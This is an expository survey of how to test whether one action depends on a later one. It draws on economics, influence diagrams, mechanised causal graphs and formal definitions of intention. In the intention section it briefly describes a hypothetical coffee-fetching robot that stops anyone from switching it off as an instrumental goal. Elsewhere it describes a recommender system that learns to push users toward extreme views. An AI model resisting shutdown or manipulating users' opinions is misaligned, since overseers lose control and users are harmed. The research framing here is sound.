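Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analysed what happens when firms know things about their own returns that the researcher doesn't. Take a made-up example in which neither of two practices affects the other's return. In half of all firms, each practice adds 2 to profit, and in the other half each subtracts 1. Most firms adopt the practices only if they raise profit, so nearly all the firms with both come from the first half, and nearly all those with neither come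 from the second. A few firms have only one practice by accident, and these come equally from both halves.

| Practices | Average gain among firms that chose | Average gain under random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate of C | 3 | 0 |

The performance test estimates a complementarity of 3 when the true value is 0. The adoption test also wrongly indicates complementarity, because the practices nearly always occur together, so agreement between the two tests is weak evidence of complementarity. Athey and Stern likewise found conditions under which several procedures are all biased in similar ways. They show that the direction of the bias depends on whether the practices really are complements and on how the unobserved returns to the practices are correlated.

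Their remedy is to estimate performance and adoption together, using variables that are unrelated to the unobserved returns. *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (Klein 2007) calls these "activity-specific instruments". In the example, one such instrument would be a subsidy of 1.5 for the first practice, given to randomly chosen firms. With the subsidy, firms in the second half gain 0.5 by adopting the first practice, so they adopt it, but they still have no reason to adopt the second. If the practices had been complements with C = 1.5, those firms would have adopted neither without the subsidy and both with it, so subsidizing the first practice would also have changed their choice about the second.

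Such an experiment resembles the one the link score is based on, except that the subsidy makes an option more attractive instead of removing it. Firms may also choose both practices at the same time, in which case neither sets up the other.

Estimating adoption and performance together also lets researchers check whether firms choose well. If firms maximise profit, the complementarity in the performance data should match the one implied by their adoption decisions. Klein points out that the framework allows for other theories, including ones in which firms change slowly or are misinformed about the costs and benefits of their own practices. A firm that always buys two machines together because its managers wrongly believe the machines need each other is in the same position as the traveller with the broken lock.

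The two tests also depend on opposite kinds of behaviour. *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* (Masschelein and Moers, 2020) derives both tests from a single profit equation. Its example is how far a company delegates decisions to middle managers and how far it rewards them on accounting figures. The performance test works best when firms choose more or less at random, because it needs some firms with the wrong combination of practices. Similarly, if every hurried traveller chose perfectly, nobody would carry the key past a working door, and there would be no trips from which to estimate V10. The adoption test works best when firms choose nearly optimally, because otherwise their choices would not reflect the complementarity.

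Masschelein and Moers compared the adoption and performance tests on simulated firms. The adoption test kept false positives at an acceptable rate and could still detect a real complementarity when firms chose fairly badly. The performance test produced too many false positives however well the firms chose, and became worse at detecting a real complementarity as their choices improved. Both tests were less reliable when the researcher left out an influence on the two practices, but the adoption test still did better. Masschelein and Moers recommend the adoption test as the default for data from firms that have made their own choices. Their results give some support for studying what agents choose instead of how well they do, although the simulated firms didn't have to plan a sequence of actions.

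### When the pay-off depends on a rival

An action's value often depends on what somebody else does next. *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) considers firms that invest before competing with a rival. A firm with a cheaper production process benefits from lower costs, and it may also benefit from how its rival reacts to those lower costs.

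Let K be the investment, x1 and x2 the actions that the investor and the rival choose afterwards, and F the investor's profit. *Princeton University's Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games (Mathematical Version)* derives the effect of a little more investment as

dF/dK = ∂F/∂K + (∂F/∂x2) × (dx2/dK)

The first term is the direct effect of the investment on the investor's profit, with both later actions held fixed. The second is the strategic effect, which is the effect of the rival's action on the investor's profit multiplied by the effect of the investment on that action. The corresponding term for the investor's own later action, x1, is zero because the investor was already choosing x1 to maximise profit, and a tiny change in x1 from that maximum makes no difference to profit.

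Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how many thousand units to make, x1 and x2, and the price in dollars is 15 − x1 − x2. Each unit costs $3 to make. Both firms sell 4 thousand units at $7 and earn $16,000 each. Let K be a reduction in the first firm's unit cost, in dollars. The direct effect on its profit is $4,000 per dollar of reduction, because the firm saves K on each of 4 thousand units. The rival responds by making K/3 thousand fewer units, which raises the price by K/3 on the same 4 thousand units, so the strategic effect is about $1,333 per dollar. The total effect is about $5,333 per dollar, at least for small reductions.

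A machine that cuts the cost from $3 to zero is too large a change for the formula, but the profit gain can still be split into direct and strategic parts. If the rival kept making 4 thousand units, the first firm would raise its output to 5.5 thousand and its profit by $14,250. The rival actually cuts its output to 3 thousand, and the first firm raises its own to 6 thousand and its profit by $20,000. The other $5,750 of that gain comes from the rival's response.

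If the machine costs $16,000, the firm buys it only if the rival can see it, because a hidden machine gets no reaction and is worth only $14,250. If the machine costs $10,000, the firm buys it either way. The rival's response is still worth $5,750, but like the coins beside the key, this large benefit doesn't affect the decision. Ellison's *Strategic Investment* uses an investment that the rival cannot observe as the benchmark for whether a firm has invested more or less than it otherwise would.

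The strategic effect can also be negative. When firms compete by setting prices, a firm with lower costs tends to charge less, and its rival usually responds by cutting its own price. The firm may then do better to invest less and avoid provoking that price cut, which is the "puppy-dog ploy" of the title. Economists call the firms' actions "strategic complements" if each firm does more when the other does more, as when two firms follow each other's price changes. Strategic complementarity relates the actions of different agents, unlike the complementarity between the key and the door.

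### An investment that keeps a rival out

An incumbent may also invest to keep a rival from entering. Ellison applies the same split to the entrant's profit, which determines whether it enters. An investment that lowers the incumbent's costs has no direct effect on the entrant, but harms it by leading the incumbent to produce more. Advertising that captures customers harms the entrant directly, but may also help it by making the incumbent less inclined to cut prices, so the overall effect could be harmful or helpful.

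In the example, the machine lowers the rival's profit from $16,000 to $9,000. If entry costs the rival $12,000, the rival enters when the incumbent has no machine and stays out when it has one. Suppose the machine now costs the incumbent $22,000. An incumbent with no potential rival wouldn't buy it, because the machine would raise its earnings by only $20,250, from $36,000 to $56,250. An incumbent certain to face the rival wouldn't buy it either, because the gain would be only $20,000. But an incumbent that can keep the rival out by buying the machine will buy it, because it earns $56,250 − $22,000 = $34,250 after paying for the machine, compared with $16,000 if it lets the rival in.

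If a law barred the rival from the market and the incumbent knew this, the incumbent would no longer buy. Removing the later action with notice therefore lowers the probability of the earlier one from 1 to 0, as in the key example. But here the later action is the rival's, and the incumbent took the earlier one to prevent it.

The proof about complementarity doesn't apply to strategic dependence, because it assumes that one agent chooses both actions in its own interest. Here the rival makes the second choice, whether to enter, and the incumbent buys the machine to change that choice. The incumbent's four values, in thousands of dollars, are V11 = 36 − 22 = 14, V10 = 34.25, V01 = 16 and V00 = 36. C is 14 − 34.25 − 16 + 36 = −0.25, although the score is 1. C is negative because the machine is worth slightly less to the incumbent when the rival enters.

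Firms can also influence rivals by restricting themselves. Munoz-Garcia (2017) observes in *Strategic Pre-Commitment* that limiting one's own future options may be beneficial if others know about it and change their behavior in response. This is an announced removal in which the agent removes its own options and the rival knows about it.

### Effects through later actions and later states

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) work out how a particular past episode would have ended if one agent had acted differently at one point. They then split the total effect of that change into the part due to how the agents would have acted afterwards and the part due to how the situation itself would have changed.

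Measuring each part with the other held fixed and adding the results generally gives the wrong total. Suppose the traveller left the key and kept to the road. Fetching the key would have saved 5 minutes in total. If only the later actions change, the traveller tries the door without the key and saves nothing. If only the situation changes, the traveller fetches the key but keeps to the road and loses 3 minutes. The two effects add up to a loss of 3 minutes. The 8-minute difference from the total effect is the complementarity between having the key and using the door.

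Triantafyllou and colleagues get around this by changing one part after the other. Their formula is

total effect = effect through later actions − reverse state effect

The effect through later actions covers the later actions of every agent, including the one that acted differently. The reverse state effect is the change in outcome when the situation returns to what it was but the later actions stay as they would be after the alternative. Subtracting it from the effect through later actions gives the total effect. For the traveller, the effect through later actions is 0 and the reverse state effect is −5, because the time saved falls from 5 minutes to 0. The total is therefore 0 − (−5) = 5. The formula always gives the correct total, but here it attributes the whole saving to the key and none to going through the door. Changing the situation first would attribute −3 to the key and 8 to the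 door. Both accounts are correct, but they differ in how they assign the 8 minutes that are saved only by having the key and going through the door.

Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At each step, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, it would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. About 0.374 of that probability (45.6%) comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and about 0.446 (54.4%) comes from the change in the patient's condition.

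The part due to later actions then has to be divided between the AI and the clinician, but their separate effects again don't add up to their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum of the effects through the AI alone and the clinician alone differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be added. The simulated clinician's share fell as the clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it.

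They also tried the method on a small grid where two programs deliver objects on instructions from a language model. When they forced one program to pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but it got no share of the effect through later actions because it couldn't move anything itself. The other program also got no share, because it didn't change what it did. A zero share can therefore mean that an agent didn't respond, or that its response had no influence of its own on the result.

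Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that such figures could help assign blame. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI might not be expected to foresee its responses. In that case, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10 instead of all of it. The calculation depends on assumptions about how chance affects the episode, because different causal models can fit the same data but give different answers about what would have happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

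A large effect through later actions shows that an action would have changed what the agents did next, but it isn't evidence of a strategic link, because the clinician may not have intended any of those changes. Testing for a strategic link would take an experiment in which the clinician knows, before choosing, that one of the later treatments will be unavailable.

### What "direct effect" means elsewhere

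Direct dependence is a relation between two actions, whereas a "direct effect" is usually part of one action's effect on an outcome. Which part counts as direct depends on what the researcher leaves out. Fudenberg and Tirole leave out the part that goes through the rival. The road home has no rival, so all 5 minutes that the key saves would count as direct. Pearl, whose analysis of causal pathways Triantafyllou and colleagues extend, leaves out whatever goes through a chosen intermediate step. If that step is going through the door, the direct effect of the key is −3 minutes, even though the direct dependence between key and door is as strong as it can be.

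In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2012) use "direct effect" for one of four reasons an agent might care about a decision. A decision has a direct effect if it influences the agent's own pay-off by some route other than another agent's decision. The other three reasons are to change what another agent wants to do, to pass on information, and to control what another agent can find out. By this definition, fetching the key has a direct effect for both the hurried traveller and the collector. Buying the machine also has a direct effect for the incumbent, because it lowers the incumbent's costs whatever the rival does, although the incumbent would not have bought it for that reason alone.

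## When one decision rule matters for another

A decision rule is the part of a policy that governs one decision. It gives the probability of each option for everything the agent might know at that point. The hurried traveller's rule at the door could be "with the key, try the door; without it, keep to the road." The traveller needs to know this rule to work out whether the key is worth fetching. But once at the door, they don't need to know the rule they followed when deciding whether to fetch the key, because they can feel in their pocket for it.

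*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) defines this one-sided relationship and shows how to identify it from a diagram of the problem.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a network of nodes and arrows without loops. Chance nodes, drawn as ovals, represent things that no agent in the diagram chooses, such as the weather. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, represent agents' choices, and utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent what an agent gets out of the situation. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node depends on the one the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the earlier node when it chooses. Koller and Milch extended these diagrams from one agent to several, each with its own decisions and utilities.

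The diagram for the walk home has two decision nodes, Key and Door, and one utility node, Minutes, which is the time saved compared with taking the road. Arrows run from Key and Door to Minutes. An information link runs from Key to Door because the traveller knows at the door whether they have the key.

### Strategic relevance

One decision is strategically relevant to another if changing the rule for the first can change which rule is best for the second. More exactly, D′ is relevant to D if there are two complete sets of decision rules that differ only at D′, and some rule for D is best given the first set but not the second.

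Suppose the traveller, when carrying the key, tries the door with probability q. Fetching the key then saves 8q − 3 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only when q is above 3/8. The door rule is therefore relevant to the key decision. Trying the door saves 8 minutes with the key and nothing without it, however often the traveller fetches the key, so the key rule is irrelevant to the door decision.

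Read literally, however, the definition would make the key rule relevant after all. If the traveller never fetches the key, the instruction "with the key, keep to the road" does no harm, because the situation never arises. It becomes a bad instruction once the key rule changes to "always fetch it." The journal version, published under the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003), adds a condition to prevent this. The old rule counts as failing only if the agent can't fix it by changing its instructions for situations that never arose before. The agent can do so here, so the key rule is not relevant.

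Hammond and colleagues extend the idea of relevance to other standards of rationality, and the same catch applies. If a rule only has to do well in situations that actually occur, the key rule matters for the door decision. The key rule stops mattering if a rule has to be best in every situation, including ones the agent never expects to be in. So whether the link between the key and the door runs only one way depends on how carefully the traveller plans.

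### A test that needs only the diagram

Koller and Milch call their graphical test s-reachability. To find out whether D′ could be relevant to D:

1. Find the utility nodes that belong to the agent who decides D and that lie downstream of D.
2. Add a new node with an arrow into D′, to stand for the rule at D′.
3. Mark D as known, along with everything the agent knows when choosing D.
4. Look for an open path from the new node to one of the utility nodes in step 1. The path may run against the arrows.

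A known node closes any path that passes through it, unless both of the path's arrows at that node point into it. A node that both arrows point into closes the path unless the agent knows its value or the value of something downstream of it. This is because once we know an effect, learning about one cause can give us information about another. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who sees a wet lawn and learns that the sprinkler was off can conclude that it rained.

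| Question | Known | Path | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the door rule matter for the key decision? | Key | door rule → Door → Minutes | Yes |
| Does the key rule matter for the door decision? | Door, Key | key rule → Key → Minutes | No, Key closes it |
| The same, if the traveller can't tell whether they have the key | Door | key rule → Key → Minutes | Yes |

If the test finds no open path, the rule at D′ is irrelevant for any probabilities and utilities. If it finds one, the rule is relevant for some probabilities and utilities on the same diagram, but may not be relevant for the actual ones. For example, the coins from earlier make the key worth fetching by itself but leave the diagram unchanged. The test still shows that the door rule could matter, even though the traveller should now fetch the key for every value of q.

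Koller and Milch used relevance between decision rules to solve games faster. Their method first settles the rules that rely on no others, then the rules that rely only on those already settled, and so on. If some rules rely on each other in a circle, it settles them together. They tried it on a game in which landowners along a new road choose what to build. Each owner sees the plots immediately to the north but not what the owner across the road will do, so owners who face each other rely on each other's rules. The method solves the game one facing pair at a time, starting from the south. Even with four landowners, standard methods would have needed a table of about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Their method solved a game with 34 landowners in about an hour and 21 minutes.

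The same order of work applies to a single agent. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes a consumer who lives for two periods. In the second, the consumer can spend only what is left from the first, plus interest and new income. The best rule for the second period is to spend everything, however much that is, so the consumer can settle this rule first and then use it to decide how much to save. In a standard influence diagram, a decision has the same options whatever happened before, which is why the traveller in the diagram above "tries" the door instead of going through it. Benthall and Lujan add explicit limits on what the agent can choose.

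### When the traveller forgets

In the last row of the table, each decision rule is relevant to the other. Suppose the traveller can't tell whether the key is in their bag, and trying a locked door wastes a minute. Trying the door is then worthwhile if they fetch the key more than one time in nine, and fetching the key is worthwhile if they try the door more than one time in three. Doing both saves 5 minutes. But doing neither and keeping to the road is also stable, because changing only the key rule loses 3 minutes and changing only the door rule loses 1, so a traveller who starts there and improves one rule at a time would never find the shortcut.

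*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in a game of matching pennies. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, and he forfeits if the two moves differ. He can't remember what he submitted, so his rule for each decision depends on his rule for the other. Fox and colleagues distinguish this from absent-mindedness, in which an agent doesn't know whether it has already made a decision. An absent-minded driver who can't tell the first exit from the second has a single rule for both, so there is no second rule that could be relevant to it.

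Someone who remembers an earlier action may still need to know the rule behind it. Suppose a sign at the start of the road shows whether the door works, which it does on half of all days. When the traveller reaches the turning for the door, they know whether they have the key but have forgotten what the sign showed. A working door saves 8 minutes and a trip to a blocked one wastes 10. If they fetch the key only when the sign shows that the door works, having the key means the door works, so they should go. If they fetch the key every day, the door still has only a 50% chance of working, and going loses a minute on average. The key rule matters because it determines what the traveller can infer from having the key. In the diagram, the open path is key rule → Key ← Door works → Minutes, with two arrows meeting at Key, which is known.

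In Koller and Milch's version, one card player sees a card and decides whether to bet. The other sees only the bet, so has to know the first player's rule to judge what the bet reveals about the card. Koller and Milch also prove that an agent never needs its earlier rules to choose well later if it remembers all its earlier choices and everything it knew when making them. Among such an agent's own decisions, only the rule for a later decision can matter for an earlier one, which is the direction of a strategic link.

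With several agents, the order of events is a poorer guide to which decision rules matter for others. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the sea, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way. She can poison the tree, Bob can call a tree doctor if it looks sick, and Alice then decides about the patio knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing. Poisoning the tree is the set-up action and building the patio is the pay-off action. Alice needs to know both later rules to decide whether to poison the tree. She needs to know Bob's earlier rule to decide about the patio, because she can infer something about the tree from whether the doctor came only if she knows when Bob would call one. Bob needs neither of her rules, since he can see whether the tree is sick.

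### Four ways a decision can matter

Relevance shows which rules an agent has to consider, but not why its own choice matters. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, identified four patterns of paths in an influence diagram that cover the possible reasons. One is the direct effect described earlier. Fetching the key has a direct effect even though its value depends on a later decision, because the traveller also makes that decision.

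The others work through another agent. Suppose a caretaker decides each evening whether to unlock the door.

- **Manipulation:** the traveller offers the caretaker a fee for unlocking it, which changes what the caretaker wants to do.
- **Signalling:** the traveller knows whether a delivery is coming, which the caretaker would open the door for, and rings the bell on those days.
- **Revealing or denying:** the traveller doesn't know about deliveries, but can switch on a lamp that lets the caretaker see whether one is waiting.

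If someone bricked up the door and told the traveller about it, the fee, the bell and the lamp would serve no purpose. All three are set-up actions for a pay-off action that someone else takes.

Pfeffer and Gal prove that an agent cares about a decision only if at least one of the four patterns is present. Conversely, wherever a pattern is present, some choice of numbers makes the agent care. The first result assumes that agents respond only to differences that matter to them. An example in Milch and Koller's *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2008) shows why such an assumption is needed. A film star wants to avoid a robot fan, and each must pick one of two restaurants. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, but neither cares about the signs themselves. If the robot let the sign guide its choice, the star would have a reason to use it too. If both ignore the sign,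 neither gains by using it.

The assumption can rule out outcomes that some players would prefer. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example in which player A sees a card that is high, medium or low and tells player B what it is, truthfully or not. B wins $30 for guessing the card correctly. A gets $10, $5 or $1 when B guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is. A therefore always wants B to guess high, so A's message carries no information and B has no reason to listen. None of the four patterns applies to A's decision, and the analyst can replace it with a random message. Yet A could say "high" every time and B could always believe it. B would still be right a third of the time, and A would always get $10 instead of the average of $10, $5 and $1.

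The patterns can be identified from the diagram alone, so they can be useful when nobody knows the exact pay-offs. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) gives the example of an intelligence agency that may contain two traitors. The most worrying members are those whose position in the diagram lets them manipulate, signal, or control what others find out, and the paths also show which reports they might falsify. This analysis identifies who could profit from lying but doesn't show that anyone has lied.

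### Putting the rules into the diagram

An influence diagram has a node for what the traveller does at the door. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the rule that determines this choice. It gives every ordinary node an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the node responds to its other parents. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule, and the mechanism of Minutes is the table of times for each combination of key and door.

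Arrows between mechanisms show what each rule adapts to. In the walk home, an arrow runs from the door rule to the key rule, opposite to the ordinary arrow from Key to Door. Arrows also run from the table of times to both rules. Koller and Milch's 2001 paper draws this kind of arrow between decisions the other way, from the decision that relies on another decision's rule to that other decision. A removal changes a mechanism if it is announced and only an ordinary node if it isn't.

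Kenton and colleagues use these graphs to re-examine a proposed design for systems that recommend online content. Such a system may learn to push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. The proposed design rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. The influence diagram suggested that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the designers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which in turn changes what the system recommends. The mechanised graph includes a path from people's reactions to the system's decision rule, but the ordinary diagram omits this path.

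### Changing one mechanism at a time

In Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure, the experimenter picks two mechanisms, holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. If it changes under at least one setting of the others, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the key rule responds to the door rule. They keep the times unchanged and give the choice at the door to a companion, who follows instructions posted at the start of the road. For one month, the companion always tries the door when the traveller has the key, and the traveller fetches the key. The next month, the companion always keeps to the road, and the traveller doesn't fetch the key. This change in the traveller's behaviour is enough to draw an arrow from the door rule to the key rule.

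To test the opposite arrow, the experimenter dictates whether the traveller takes the key and leaves them free to choose what to do at the door. In months when the traveller has to leave the key behind, they would normally never reach the door with it, so the experimenter puts a key in their pocket on a few trips. The traveller tries the door on those trips just as they do in other months, so there is no arrow.

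A single response is enough to establish an arrow, but ruling one out requires trying every setting of all the other mechanisms, which is feasible in a small simulation but not on a real road. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient search procedures exist, though they usually require further assumptions.

In a second round of tests, the experimenter labels some arrows "terminal", meaning that the agent cares about the thing at the other end for its own sake. The experimenter cuts off everything downstream of that thing and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in how the thing comes about. The response should disappear once the experimenter also cuts off the effects of the agent's own decision.

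### Why the arrows match s-reachability

Lemma 3 in Kenton and colleagues' paper shows that the experiment and the graphical test agree. Under their assumptions, the procedure draws an arrow from the mechanism of Y to the rule for decision D exactly when Y is s-reachable from D. Y can be another decision, a chance node or a utility node. Both halves of the proof are adapted from Koller and Milch.

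Suppose Y isn't s-reachable from D. The best option at D is the one with the highest expected utility, given what the agent knows and counting only utilities downstream of D. No open path connects Y's mechanism to those utilities, so changing that mechanism doesn't change their probabilities. The agent therefore faces the same problem and solves it in the same way. This holds for every setting of the other mechanisms, so the procedure never draws an arrow from Y's mechanism to D's.

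If Y is s-reachable from D, Koller and Milch's completeness proof constructs a case with the same diagram in which the best rule at D changes with the mechanism of Y. An experimenter who can set any mechanism can create that case. In the key example, they could replace the times with a prize that the traveller wins if the key is fetched and the door is tried, or if neither happens. The traveller should then fetch the key if the companion always tries the door, and leave it if the companion never does. This works even with coins beside the key or with a key that takes 9 minutes to fetch, because the traveller now cares only about the prize.

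### What fails without the assumptions

The proof assumes that agents choose the best available option in every situation. A traveller who fetches the key out of habit doesn't respond to the companion's instructions, so the procedure misses an arrow that should be there according to the diagram. Random mistakes are less of a problem. If a traveller's chance of error depends only on how much better one option is than another, the traveller would still behave identically in identical problems, so the first half of the proof still holds.

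The procedure also needs a fixed way of breaking ties, which Kenton and colleagues describe as ruling out unmotivated switches. Without the key, the traveller in the original example does equally well by trying the locked door or walking past it. If they happened to try it in months when the experimenter made them leave the key, and walked past it in other months, the procedure would draw an arrow from the key rule to the door rule even though the traveller had no reason to switch. If trying the locked door wasted a minute, the tie and the false arrow would disappear.

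The agents must learn of each change and be able to respond to it. A traveller who never sees the companion's instructions can't respond, and neither can a program whose policy is fixed after training. Without a response, the arrows would be missing, and the traveller would look like part of the environment rather than an agent.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any node. Suppose they can only vary how often the door works between every day and 19 days in 20. The traveller needs it to work at least three days in eight, so they always fetch the key, and the experimenter sees no response. Utilities are even harder to control. An experimenter can pay prizes but can't stop a collector from liking keys, so they may never reach the setting in which the collector would respond to the door. In practice, an arrow is often missing only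 because nobody made a large enough change.

Two more assumptions matter mainly when the experimenter goes on to identify the agents. The first is that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate connected group in the diagram. A person and a robot that share a goal break this assumption, and the procedure merges them into one agent. The second is that only decisions have terminal arrows coming in. Whether this holds depends on which nodes the experimenter included. If the diagram leaves out a caretaker who resets the lock in response to what travellers do, the lock will appear as a decision.

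### An arrow compared with a link score

An arrow from the door rule to the key rule means that some change in the door rule, in some version of the problem, would change which key rule the traveller adopts. A link score measures the difference between two particular cases, one with a later action and one without it. Strategic relevance with the actual times is less general than the arrow but more general than the link score, because it allows any change in the later rule but leaves everything else as it is.

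| Case | Arrow | Relevant with these numbers | Link score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key alone | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Coins worth 4 minutes beside the key | Yes | No | 0 |
| A key that takes 9 minutes to fetch | Yes | No | 0 |
| A key that also opens a second door, which saves 7 minutes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Coins beside the key, and a traveller who makes mistakes | Yes | No | 0.367 |

In the fourth row, the traveller would leave the key if they were going to keep to the road. If only the first door is removed, the traveller still fetches the key, because the planner works out a new policy that uses the second door, and that trip is still 4 minutes shorter than the road. The last row shows the noisy traveller from earlier, who scores above zero even though fetching the key is the best choice whatever happens at the door.

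Replanning can also produce a score where there is no direct arrow. Kenton and colleagues describe a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward for each. The actor's only objective is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's only objective is to predict correctly. If the consequences of an action change while the critic's ratings stay fixed, the actor makes the same choices as before, so no arrow runs from those consequences to the actor's rule. Instead, arrows run from the consequences to the critic's rule and from the critic's rule to the actor's.

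A traveller who follows a guidebook is in the same position as the actor. If the door closes and the book stays the same, the traveller still fetches the key. If the book's author hears of the closure and revises the book first, the traveller leaves the key behind, and the link score is 1. Under the assumptions above, a score above zero therefore shows that some chain of arrows leads to the set-up action's rule, but not how many other rules had to change along the way.

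## Testing what a set-up action is for

The climber described earlier buys rescue insurance only when the mountain is open, but he would climb even without it. He buys it so that someone else will pay if he needs rescuing. A link score shows that a later action matters to an earlier choice, but it doesn't show what the earlier action was meant to achieve.

One way to test why a climber buys rescue insurance is to give him the same cover for free. If his employer offered to pay for any rescue, he would still climb but would stop buying insurance.

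### Fixing the outcome in advance

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into a definition. Suppose an agent does a when it could have done a′. Take a set of outcomes O, and imagine that they will turn out as a would have made them turn out, whatever the agent does. The set passes the test if a′ is then at least as good:

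expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′, with O fixed as a would have left it

Expected utility is the average value to the agent, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller set inside it passes. The agent intends to affect every outcome that belongs to a minimal set.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, going to jail is worth −200, and he doesn't care what happens to Sibella. If the risk of jail is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis wouldn't plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0 and Louis would still plant the bomb,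 so he doesn't intend her death.

Fixing both deaths would also make doing nothing worth 100, so without the minimality condition, Sibella's death would count as intended merely because it was in the same set as Rufus's. The condition excludes it because fixing Rufus's death alone is enough.

Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis and planting the bomb is still worth 80. If one of the two people were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, so he would still plant the bomb. If both were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so he would not. The smallest set of outcomes that passes the test contains both deaths, so he intends both. Testing each death separately would not identify either as intended.

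The answer can also depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and any programme has an overhead of 1. He picks a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8, over one with 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6. If he were going to get the 5 schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, more than the first, so compared with the second programme he intends only to support schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both, because getting only the schools or only the clinics anyway would be worth less than 8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the analyst choose a "reference set" of alternatives, often just the default action. For the traveller, the natural alternative is leaving the key.

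### Particular outcomes and instrumental goals

This definition identifies what an agent wants to affect, such as whether a patient lives, but not which result it wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a second step, in which the intended result is the best one that the agent considers possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this second step goes wrong when luck produces the best result. In their example, a program recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program an even higher reward. The second step then implies that the program intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep, even though it can't influence whether the user falls asleep.

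Ward and colleagues instead fix particular outcomes in particular circumstances. They also require the set of circumstances to be minimal, which excludes the nights when the user falls asleep. The program intends the user to watch on the other nights, when its recommendation makes the difference.

Their definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. A robot that has to fetch coffee gets beans, works the espresso machine and stops anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If the beans were already in the machine, or nobody could switch the robot off, it could skip the corresponding step. It therefore intends each result, even if it values only the coffee.

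Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the influence diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to that outcome and on to something the agent values. They also prove that any diagram with such a path can be given numbers for which the agent intends the outcome. As with strategic relevance, the diagram alone shows only whether this is possible.

### The guarantee test

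These definitions require the agent's utilities, but Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that does not. The observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. The guarantee test applies this to a set-up action. The experimenter guarantees the result that the action would have achieved, tells the agent beforehand, and checks whether it still takes the action.

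Suppose the caretaker leaves the door to the shortcut unlocked and puts up a sign saying so. The trip now takes 20 − 8 = 12 minutes without fetching the key and 15 minutes with fetching it. A traveller who wanted the key only for the door stops fetching it. The collector, to whom a new key is worth 5 minutes, still fetches it, because the effective time is 15 − 5 = 10 minutes, which is less than 12.

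| | Ordinary day | Door blocked, with notice | Door unlocked, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried traveller, with key / without | 15 / 20: fetches | 23 / 20: leaves | 15 / 12: leaves |
| Collector, with key / without | 10 / 20: fetches | 18 / 20: fetches | 10 / 12: fetches |

(The collector's figures with the key are minutes of travel minus the 5 minutes that the key is worth.)

The experimenter has to choose carefully what to supply. If they handed out copies of the key instead of unlocking the door, the hurried traveller would leave the original on its hook, but so would a collector who wanted only one key. A copy both opens the door and adds to a collection, so the experimenter couldn't tell which of the two the traveller wanted.

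### How it compares with removal

Blocking the door adds 8 minutes to the trip with the key, and unlocking it takes 8 minutes off the trip without the key. Either way, fetching the key goes from saving 5 minutes to adding 3, so the two tests give the same result. This also holds for a traveller whose choices are partly random, if the chance of fetching the key depends only on how much time it saves.

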